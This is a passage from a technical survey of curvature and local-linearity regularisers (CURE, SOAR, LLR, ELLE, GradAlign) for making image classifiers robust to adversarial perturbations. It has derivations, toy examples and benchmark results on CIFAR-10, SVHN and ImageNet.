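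Their Theorem 1 connects this to robustness. As before, let $c$ be the rise in loss that changes the label and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Let $u$ be its eigenvector, and suppose the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. A perturbation of length $\alpha$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, so no attack can succeed until this reaches $c$. An attacker who walks along $u$ gains $|g^\top u|\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, which gives a length that certainly suffices. Setting the first expression equal to $c$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives the lower bound on the shortest successful perturbation $r^*$ quoted earlier. The second expression gives an upper bound of the same form, with $|g^\top u|$ in place of $\|g\|$:

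$$\|r^*\| \le \frac{2c}{|g^\top u| + \sqrt{(g^\top u)^2 + 2\nu c}}.$$

With $c = 1$, $\|g\| = 1$ and $\nu = 4$, the attacker needs $\alpha + 2\alpha^2 \ge 1$, which first holds at $\alpha = 0.5$. Without curvature the distance would be 1, so this much curvature can halve it. If $|g^\top u| = 0.5$, the true distance lies between 0.50 and 0.59. Raising $\nu$ to 12 lowers this range to 0.33–0.37.

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along $u$. On CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and $u$ was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The gradient is therefore a reasonable guess at the direction of high curvature, and CURE relies on this.

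### From the Hessian to one finite difference

A penalty on curvature could use the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the squared Frobenius norm of $H$ (the sum of its squared entries). The full matrix has more than nine million entries, but a random vector $z$ with independent standard normal entries gives the same quantity on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\|Hz\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\, z^\top H^2 z = \operatorname{trace}(H^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

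The product $Hz$ needs only two gradients, because

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x + hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)}{h}.$$

Random directions are wasteful when only a few eigenvalues are large. On average, a random direction has 1/3,072 of its squared length along any given eigenvector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length, and absorbed the factor $1/h^2$ into the penalty weight $\gamma$:

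$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x + hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_2^2\Big], \qquad z = \frac{\text{sign}(g)}{\|\text{sign}(g)\|_2}.$$

Using the gradient itself instead of its sign gave almost identical results.

The point $x + hz$ lies on the line from the image $x$ to the FGSM corner, so CURE evaluates the loss in the same region as a single-step attack. It compares the loss gradients at $x + hz$ and $x$ without fitting the label at $x + hz$. Because CURE penalises both positive and negative curvature, it removes the loophole that lets a network lower its FGSM loss through strongly negative curvature.

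The step $h$ has to be finite because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. Consider a unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 0.01)$. The exact second derivative at $x = 0$ is zero, but a step of 0.03 crosses the seam and registers the full change in slope. With an infinitesimal step, only the curvature of the softmax and the logarithm would remain. For locally linear logits with Jacobian $J$, this is

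$$H = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

known as the Gauss–Newton matrix.

On CIFAR-10 the step grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed there. Since $z$ has unit length, a step of 1.5 changes each colour value by about 0.027. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is about 7/255, close to the usual perturbation limit. The experiments probably used this scale, although the paper describes pixel values as running from 0 to 255. On that larger scale the step would change each value by a small fraction of one grey level, which is too little to serve its purpose.

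### What CURE misses

With the step set to reach the FGSM point, the toy losses give:

| Toy loss | IGR penalty | CURE penalty | Largest rise in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bend | 1 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Twist | 1 | 4 | 0.3 |

CURE penalises the twist more than the bend, which IGR could not do. Its penalty depends on changes in both the gradient's length and its direction, whereas GradAlign's depends only on changes in direction. But CURE does not penalise the plane, which is the most vulnerable of the three.

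The penalty can also miss curvature in directions other than the one it measures. The loss $x_1 + 20x_2^2$ rises by 0.3 at the corner $(0.1, 0.1)$, as much as the twist, yet its gradient at the FGSM point is the same as at the origin, so the penalty is zero. Real networks do not seem to behave this way. During CURE fine-tuning, an estimate of the Hessian's full Frobenius norm from 100 random directions fell along with the curvature in the penalised direction.

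The clean loss has to prevent steep planes. Take two classes and let the correct logit exceed the wrong one by a margin that is locally linear with slope $a$. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, then

$$\|g\| = a(1-p), \qquad \nu = a^2 p(1-p), \qquad \|g\|^2 = \nu\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.9$ the squared gradient is one ninth of the curvature, so a small curvature forces a small gradient. At $p = 0.01$ it is 99 times the curvature. The loss surface can therefore be steep with little curvature where the network is confidently wrong, and the clean loss acts most strongly on those images. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this relation for any number of classes, up to the error of the Gauss–Newton approximation.

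Penalising the curvature of a cross-entropy loss also tends to shrink its gradient, so any robustness CURE produces, including in the original experiment, cannot be credited to flatness alone.

The same formulas show that a network can again lower the penalty simply by scaling up its logits. With a margin of 2 and a slope of 1, the curvature is 0.105. Multiplying the logits by five reduces it to 0.0011. A finite step helps only if it reaches a point where the network is less certain. CURE therefore needs the same checks for gradient masking as IGR.

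### Is CURE comparable to adversarial training?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary pretrained networks with CURE for 20 epochs. The results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, were:

| Training | Clean: ResNet-18 | Clean: WideResNet | Robust: ResNet-18 | Robust: WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
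| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

A ResNet-18 fine-tuned with CURE on SVHN had 28.4% accuracy under PGD-10 at 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training and 0.9% for standard training. CURE also had lower clean accuracy than adversarial training, 91.1% compared with 93%.

The paper calls these results "comparable" to adversarial training and elsewhere "slightly worse". It suggests that higher-order effects or poorly chosen values of $\gamma$ and $h$ might explain the shortfall. The gaps on CIFAR-10 are 7.4 and 4.4 points. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues, who used their own network designs and training schedule.

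CURE's ResNet-18 result looks much weaker against a later baseline. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla et al., 2021) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-10. It reached 51.06% accuracy under PGD-20 with five restarts when training was stopped early, and 49.25% when it was not. Its clean accuracy with early stopping was 81.62%, almost the same as CURE's. The training recipes differ, but CURE's robust accuracy is 13 to 15 points lower on the same architecture, so it is hard to call the two results comparable.

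The robustness appears to be real. On the WideResNet, PGD-100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone. If the network's gradients were misleading, SPSA should have done better than PGD. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the CURE networks and measured accuracies of 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18, both less than three points below the original figures. Mądry and colleagues' network also lost three points, while several other defences in the same test lost more than 20.

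Qin and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They retrained both methods on the same architectures with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and used a multi-targeted attack, which tries each wrong class in turn. The gaps on wide networks are:

| Networks | Attack | Adversarial training | CURE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | PGD-20 | 45.8% | 41.4% | 4.4 |
| Published | AutoAttack | 44.04% | 38.50% | 5.5 |
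| Published | Multi-targeted | 44.54% | 37.57% | 7.0 |
| Retrained, 28 layers | Multi-targeted | 48.79% | 45.43% | 3.4 |
| Retrained, 40 layers | Multi-targeted | 49.79% | 45.51% | 4.3 |

Retraining improved CURE by almost eight points. Qin and colleagues attribute the gains from retraining largely to the learning rate schedule, so softplus may have contributed little. The stronger attack also narrowed adversarial training's lead. On the 28-layer networks, that lead was 8.2 points under a weaker 20-step attack, so part of it came from robustness to weak attacks.

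CURE therefore falls short of adversarial training in all of these comparisons, by three to seven points on wide networks. It still does remarkably well for a method that never fits a label to a perturbed image, and its results support the claim that a smoother loss contributes to robustness.

CURE may be hard to tune. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, could not reproduce its published results with either the released code or their own implementation, although Qin and colleagues got better results than those published.

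### Later penalties on the Hessian

An obvious improvement would be to penalise the gradient and the curvature together. SOAR, the method of Ma and colleagues, does this by combining them in one matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} H & g \\ g^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\delta \\ 1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\! M \begin{pmatrix}\delta \\ 1\end{pmatrix} - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

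The box of half-width $\varepsilon$ fits inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, so the quadratic model of the loss can rise by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(d\varepsilon^2 + 1)\|M\|_F - \tfrac{1}{2}$. SOAR estimates $\|M\|_F$ from $\|Mz\|$, using one random vector $z$. The average of $\|Mz\|$ can be up to 20% smaller than $\|M\|_F$, so the penalty is not always an upper bound.

When Ma and colleagues computed the derivatives at clean images, the rescaling loophole made the penalty ineffective, and the network's average confidence on test images rose to 99.99%. They then computed the derivatives at a single-step adversarial example instead, but average confidence was still 97.71%, compared with 70.33% for a network trained with PGD.

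The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depend heavily on the attack. All three networks below are ten-layer ResNets. The attack in the last column is AutoAttack's targeted APGD on logit differences.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 training | 80.64% | 42.86% | 38.99% |
| First-order penalty | 65.84% | 32.28% | 27.56% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 18.25% |

SOAR appears to beat adversarial training by 13 points under PGD-20, but under the stronger attack it is worse than a penalty with no curvature term. Ma and colleagues argue that masking cannot fully explain SOAR's apparent robustness, since the gradient-free Square Attack still left 35.94% accuracy. They are right, but the 18.25% left by the stronger attack is already an upper limit on the network's real robustness. SOAR did better at 4/255, with 52.64%, but still trailed adversarial training at 60.11%.

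Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, avoid the softmax problem by penalising the margin, the difference $f$ between the correct logit and a wrong one. Their bound does not assume a quadratic loss. For two classes, it implies that no perturbation with an $\ell_p$ norm below $R$ can change the label if

$$R\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_q + \tfrac{1}{2}R^2 K_R \le f(x),$$

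where $\ell_q$ is the dual norm and $K_R$ is the largest operator norm of the margin's Hessian (the most it can stretch a unit vector) within distance $R$ of the image. Since $K_R$ is too expensive to compute, the penalty uses the Hessian at the image itself, which brings the quadratic assumption back in. Training also searches for the most curved direction for every wrong class, with ten steps per search. And because the margin of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, the exact penalty makes sense only with smooth activations.

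The evidence is preliminary. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), this penalty gave more robustness than penalising the margin's gradient alone. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave less robustness than adversarial training over most of the tested range of perturbation sizes.

Another problem is that a Hessian norm depends on the scale of the loss. Halving the loss halves both the gradient and the Hessian without changing the shape of the surface. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore define normalised curvature as $\|H\|_2/(\|g\|_2 + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the toy losses this is about 0, 8 and 20. It separates shape from steepness but, like CURE's penalty, is zero on the plane.

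They also avoid measuring curvature at individual images. A network's normalised curvature has an upper bound that depends only on the curvature and maximum slope of each layer, so they penalise those instead. The activation is a softplus shifted to pass through zero,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{\beta x}}{2},$$

whose normalised curvature never exceeds $\beta$. Training learns a $\beta$ for each activation layer and penalises large values. Srinivas and colleagues report more robustness than standard training at no cost in clean accuracy.

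### Curvature from the activation function

Changing the activation function is cheaper than penalising derivatives. In the experiments of *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), explicit penalties on curvature-related terms made training about four times slower than standard training. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = w_2^\top \sigma(W_1 x)$, Singla and colleagues write the input Hessian as

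$$\nabla_x^2 f = W_1^\top \operatorname{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1 x) \odot w_2\big) W_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the weights stay the same, halving the second derivative $\sigma''$ of the activation halves the Hessian. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, activations with larger second derivatives did lead to larger top eigenvalues.

They then varied the second derivative with the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, whose largest second derivative is $\beta/2$. The function approaches a ReLU as $\beta$ grows. After full PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was:

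| Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% |
| 0.5 (SiLU) | 56.15% | 48.91% |
| 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% |
| 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% |
| 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% |
| Unbounded (ReLU) | 82.46% | 49.25% |

Low curvature nearly closes the gap between training and test performance, but mostly by worsening the fit to the training images. It also reduces robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the ReLU network's robust accuracy fell from 25.91% at its best checkpoint to 18.81% at the end of training, while the SiLU network's fell only from 25.82% to 24.29%. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, so this benefit disappears with early stopping.

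The most robust activation in that table has a maximum second derivative of 5. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* later identified 4 to 10 as the best range. In its main comparison on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 whose activation had a maximum second derivative of 7 reached 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU, 51.69% for GELU and 48.08% for SiLU. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern recurred across two architectures, two datasets and three adversarial training methods.

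These results do not fit a simple rule that less curvature means more robustness. The 2026 work's explanation also concerns the Hessian with respect to the weights rather than the pixels, measured in networks trained without adversarial examples. The range probably depends on the training setup. A network can reproduce the effect of a sharper activation by multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, so networks with very different values of $\sigma''$ can compute the same function.

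## Penalising the error of a linear approximation (LLR and ELLE)

CURE compares gradients at two points. A trainer can instead compare loss values, by checking how far the loss at a perturbed image lies from the value that the gradient at the clean image predicts. The difference is the linear-fit error:

$$e(\delta) = \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - g^\top\delta\,\big|.$$

Writing the change in loss as an integral of the gradient along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ shows how this relates to CURE:

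$$e(\delta) = \Big|\int_0^1 \big(\nabla_x\ell(x+t\delta) - g\big)^\top\delta\;dt\Big|.$$

A change in the gradient contributes to the linear-fit error only to the extent that it points along $\delta$. On the twist, the gradient turns from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$ on the way to the FGSM point. CURE penalises this change, but the linear-fit error at the FGSM point is zero because the change is at right angles to the step. At the corner $(0.1, 0.1)$ the error is 0.2. A penalty computed from loss values therefore needs a carefully chosen $\delta$.

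### LLR

Qin and colleagues search the box for the point $\delta^*$ where the linear-fit error is greatest. Call that greatest error $e_{\max}$. By the triangle inequality, every perturbation in the box satisfies

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |g^\top\delta| + e_{\max}.$$

This closely resembles Finlay and Oberman's bound. The local linearity regulariser, LLR, puts both parts of the bound into the training loss:

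$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x) + \lambda\, e(\delta^*) + \mu\,|g^\top\delta^*|\Big].$$

The search starts from a random point in the box and takes a few projected gradient steps to increase $e$. Up to sign, the gradient of $e$ with respect to $\delta$ is $\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta) - g$, the same difference that CURE penalises. This gradient is zero at the image itself, so the search needs a random start. Because the search can move in any direction, it also finds curvature that CURE misses. For example, the loss $x_1 + 20x_2^2$ has a CURE penalty of zero but a maximum linear-fit error of 0.2.

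| Toy loss | Error at the FGSM point | Greatest error | Largest rise in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bend | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Twist | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

On the bend and the twist, the greatest error plus the slope term $|g^\top\delta^*| = 0.1$ exactly equals the largest rise. On the plane, however, the error is zero everywhere, so the search has no gradient to follow and $\delta^*$ stays at its random start. The slope term then averages 0.25, half the true rise.

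Rescaling the logits is less of a loophole here than it is for IGR or CURE. Suppose there are two classes and the margin changes linearly from 2 at the image to −1 at the worst point in the box, where the prediction is wrong. The linear-fit error at that point is 0.83, and multiplying the logits by five raises it to 5.0. If the margin falls only to 1, the same rescaling lowers the error from 0.067 to 0.0064, but in that case the box contains no adversarial example. This protection depends on the search finding the worst point.

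Is the slope term necessary? For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues prove that

$$|g^\top\delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(e_{\max} + |r|\big)},$$

where $r$ is the error of the Gauss–Newton model of the loss. If $r$ is negligible and $e_{\max} = 0.02$, the slope term is at most 0.21 at $p_y = 0.9$ and 0.63 at $p_y = 0.1$. A small linear-fit error thus limits the slope by itself, but only loosely on images that the network gets wrong. In their experiments, dropping the slope term cost 1.75 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. The larger loss on ImageNet may reflect lower confidence in the correct label, since the task has 1,000 classes.

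### Why a short search can be enough

Qin and colleagues first measured $e_{\max}$ during ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With one or two PGD steps, it was around 10 and the final network had 0.0% robust accuracy. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Bending the loss surface to defeat a short attack lowers the PGD training loss, but it raises the LLR penalty if the search finds the nonlinearity. Once the surface is nearly linear, a longer search finds little more.

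They tested this by training with very short searches and no slope term. The robust accuracies below are under the multi-targeted attack.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.46% | 44.50% |

LLR worked with a two-step search, and the resulting linear-fit errors were similar to those from 20-step PGD training. A one-step search was not enough, so a network can evidently remain curved in ways that a sufficiently weak search doesn't detect.

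### LLR on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used longer searches, with 10 steps for a 28-layer network and 15 for a 40-layer one. Both attacks below work on differences between logits and take 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. The untargeted attack raises whichever wrong logit is currently highest. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the outputs on clean and adversarial images. The results for the 40-layer networks, all with softplus activations, were:

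| Training | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training leads narrowly under the untargeted attack, but LLR is three points ahead under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues argue that LLR loses less accuracy under the stronger attack because it makes the loss more linear, so a weak attack finds most of what a strong one would. The drop from the weaker attack to the stronger is 2.1 points for LLR and 5.5 for adversarial training, but only 1.1 for TRADES, which has no explicit linearity term. A published TRADES network with a different architecture also scored 52.58% under the multi-targeted attack, almost the same as LLR.

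On ImageNet at 4/255, a 152-layer network trained with a two-step LLR search had 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. It also had higher clean accuracy (72.7% vs. 69.2%) and trained about five times faster. The evaluation covered 1,000 images and left out the multi-targeted attack because of the compute it requires. On CIFAR-10, that attack reduced the accuracy of adversarial training more than that of LLR, so including it would probably not have put adversarial training ahead.

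LLR lost this advantage at 16/255. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, because the attacks visibly erased objects and added parts of others.

### ELLE

LLR needs both a search and double backpropagation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* had already in 2022 brought a penalty on the linear-fit error to single-step training. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, went further and removed the gradient from the penalty. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the box around the image, picks a point between them and checks whether the loss there matches a straight-line interpolation:

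$$x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b, \qquad E_{\text{lin}} = \big(\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1. The full training loss is the loss on an FGSM example plus $\lambda E_{\text{lin}}$. FGSM still needs an input gradient, but not double backpropagation.

The link to curvature is easy to derive for a quadratic loss. Let $v = x_b - x_a$. Along the segment, the loss is

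$$\ell(x_a + tv) = \ell(x_a) + bt + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2, \qquad \kappa = v^\top H v,$$

where $b$ is the slope at $x_a$. In the interpolation error, the constant and the slope cancel:

$$b\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\alpha^2 - \alpha\big(b + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\kappa.$$

Hence $E_{\text{lin}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2(v^\top H v)^2$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove the same relation, up to a cubic remainder, for any loss with three continuous derivatives. On the twist with endpoints $(-0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.1)$, the losses at the ends are 0.1 and 0.3, so linear interpolation gives 0.2 at the midpoint. The actual loss there is 0, so the penalty is 0.04. Endpoints on the $x_1$ axis would give a penalty of zero.

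Averaging the quadratic formula over $\alpha$ and the random endpoints gives

$$\mathbb{E}[E_{\text{lin}}] = \frac{\varepsilon^4}{270}\Big(2\|H\|_F^2 + (\operatorname{trace} H)^2 - 0.6\sum_i H_{ii}^2\Big),$$

which is zero only if $H$ is zero. On average, then, no direction of curvature escapes ELLE, unlike CURE. But random segments rarely follow the most curved directions, and the factor $\varepsilon^4/270$ is only about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ at 8/255. That helps explain why useful values of $\lambda$ run from 4,000 to 20,000.

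ELLE depends heavily on its FGSM examples. It has no slope term, so its penalty is zero wherever the loss is linear, however steep. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed the attack and trained on clean SVHN images with the penalty alone, accuracy under PGD-20 at 12/255 was 5.07%, compared with 32.17% for full ELLE. LLR also computes its classification loss only on clean images, but it searches for the worst linearisation error and penalises the slope, which probably explains much of its greater robustness.

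### The adaptive variant

In the first 15 epochs of plain FGSM training, the interpolation error was about ten times larger than with ELLE, yet the network had not collapsed. A constant penalty therefore seems stronger than necessary for much of training. The adaptive variant, ELLE-A, starts with $\lambda = 0$ and raises it to a preset maximum whenever a batch's error exceeds the mean of all earlier batches' errors by more than two standard deviations. Otherwise $\lambda$ shrinks by 1% per batch, so it halves in about 69 batches.

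This works only if the error rises before catastrophic overfitting sets in. Teymourian and colleagues saw it begin to rise about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged, although it peaked much later. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ELLE-A reached 44.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.78% for ELLE. The jumps became more frequent at larger perturbation budgets.

### Large budgets and long schedules

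The natural rival is N-FGSM, a single-step method with no penalty. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget before the gradient step and does not clip the result. ELLE-A can also be added to N-FGSM. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 on SVHN. Accuracies under AutoAttack were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 26/255 | CIFAR-100, 26/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
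|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% | 11.71% | 3.64% | 22.20% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% | 12.25% | 2.87% | 19.97% |
| N-FGSM | 44.81% | 20.59% | 10.96% | 1.17% | 21.18% |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 45.05% | 20.48% | 12.03% | 4.37% | 26.35% |
| PGD-10 training | 46.95% | 24.77% | 14.42% | 6.09% | 32.98% |

ELLE avoided collapse at every budget, but it did not always produce a more robust network than N-FGSM. At 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM alone did better than ELLE alone, and adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM changed little. The clearest gain was on SVHN, where the combination beat N-FGSM by five points. At 26/255 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of every single-step method was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM cut clean accuracy from 37.73% to 26.77%.

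The ImageNet results are similar. At 8/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 13.32% to 14.58%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. At 2/255, where N-FGSM alone did not collapse, adding ELLE-A lowered accuracy from 44.54% to 42.20%.

ELLE has a stronger case when training runs longer. Over 200 epochs, N-FGSM collapsed from 8/255 upwards on SVHN and from 18/255 on CIFAR-10, while ELLE did not collapse at any budget. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the final accuracies under PGD-20 were:

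| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

PGD-20 probably overstates these networks' robustness. In the 30-epoch experiments at 26/255, ELLE scored 17.80% under PGD-20 but 11.71% under AutoAttack. In runs of 1,000 epochs at 18/255 and above, N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness within a few epochs. ELLE's robustness declined smoothly because of robust overfitting, which the penalty does not prevent. Robust overfitting affected ELLE-A more than ELLE in the 200-epoch runs, so the lighter penalty is not always the better choice.

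Resistance to collapse also depends on the weight $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, ELLE still collapsed with $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Raising $\lambda$ to $100{,}000$ prevented collapse but reduced robustness at smaller budgets. Teymourian and colleagues found in 2026 that the best weight for CIFAR-10 was not the best for a set of medical images.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the main claim. They tuned ELLE-A separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and it prevented collapse in every setting they tried. They also compared it with certified training, which computes guaranteed bounds on how far a network's outputs can move anywhere in the box and uses them to limit that movement. On CIFAR-10 at budgets of 20/255 and above, certified training matched or beat ELLE-A under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, ELLE-A was clearly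 better, perhaps because the network lacked the capacity to keep its bounds tight and still separate 100 classes.

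## Aligning gradient directions (GradAlign)

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalises differences in the input gradient's direction between nearby points and ignores changes in its length. This is narrower than LLR and ELLE, which measure how far the loss departs from a straight line or plane. IGR, CURE and LLR compute the classification loss on clean images, whereas GradAlign is added to FGSM training to keep the single-step attack accurate, so that training on the attack's examples continues to work.

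### The alignment measure

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the box. To measure how nearly this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box, and average it over images and random points:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta \sim \mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)} \Big[\cos\big(g(x),\, g(x+\eta)\big)\Big].$$

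They call this quantity gradient alignment. It equals one for a linear loss and is close to zero when gradients within the box are nearly perpendicular. The GradAlign penalty is one minus the cosine, added to the loss on FGSM examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(g(x),\, g(x+\eta))\big)\Big].$$

GradAlign uses a random point, whereas LLR searches for the point where linearity fails worst. A random point seems to be good enough, because gradient alignment rose and fell together with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations in all of the GradAlign paper's experiments. The penalty needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

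### One filter can cause a collapse

The collapse described earlier, in which a ResNet-18's alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, prompted the idea for the penalty. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single-step attack had been almost as damaging as the multi-step one. Teymourian and colleagues later found that alignment starts to fall at about the time ELLE's interpolation error starts to rise, early enough to warn of a collapse. Researchers disagree about whether the fall in alignment also causes the collapse.

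Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a much smaller network to see what changes inside it. It had four 3-by-3 convolutional filters, a ReLU and a single fully connected layer. At 10/255 it collapsed around epoch 6, as the ResNet did. The PGD loss grew by an order of magnitude while the FGSM loss fell.

One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector. A Laplace filter's weights cancel out on smooth patches, so pixel noise can account for much of its output. After the collapse, this filter kept its direction, but it and its outgoing weights grew far larger than the rest. Setting the filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

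The arithmetic is simple for a network with one filter. Suppose the filter looks at $k$ separate patches of the image, and let $u_j$ be the outgoing weight for patch $j$. Let $a_j$ be 1 if the ReLU for that patch is active at the clean image and 0 if it is not, and let $a'_j$ be the same for the noisy image. Then

$$\cos\big(g(x),\, g(x+\eta)\big) = \frac{\sum_j u_j^2\, a_j a'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2\, a_j \;\sum_j u_j^2\, a'_j}}.$$

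On clean images the Laplace-like filter gave mostly negative values, so few units were active. Adding noise activated nearly half of the units. If 4 of 100 equally weighted units are active without noise, 49 are active with it and 2 are active both times, the cosine between the two gradients is $2/\sqrt{4 \cdot 49}$, or 0.14. An ordinary filter's output hardly changes under such noise, so nearly the same set of units stays active and the cosine stays near one.

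The formula also shows how the penalty can act on a ReLU network. The indicators $a_j$ and $a'_j$ have zero derivative almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use them to change where a unit switches. Instead, gradient descent can raise the cosine by shrinking the outgoing weights of units that the noise switches on or off.

In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for catastrophic overfitting. They therefore penalised gradient misalignment directly, which does not require identifying such filters.

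### Why FGSM training starts well

FGSM training normally works for a while before it collapses. A lemma in the same paper explains the good start for a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer. The filters $w$ and the outgoing weights are independent Gaussians, the biases are zero, and each patch $z$ is uniform on $[0,1]^p$ with $p \ge 2$. As the numbers of patches and filters grow without limit,

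$$\cos\big(g(x),\, g(x+\eta)\big) \;\ge\; \max\left\{1 - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\Big[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|,\, z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\Big]^{1/2},\; 0.5\right\}.$$

The proof assumes independent random weights, so the products between different filters average to zero. This leaves the share of active units that stay active when noise is added, with each unit weighted by the squared length of its filter. Because the noise is symmetric, an active unit has at least a 50% chance of staying active, which gives the bound of 0.5 however large the budget is.

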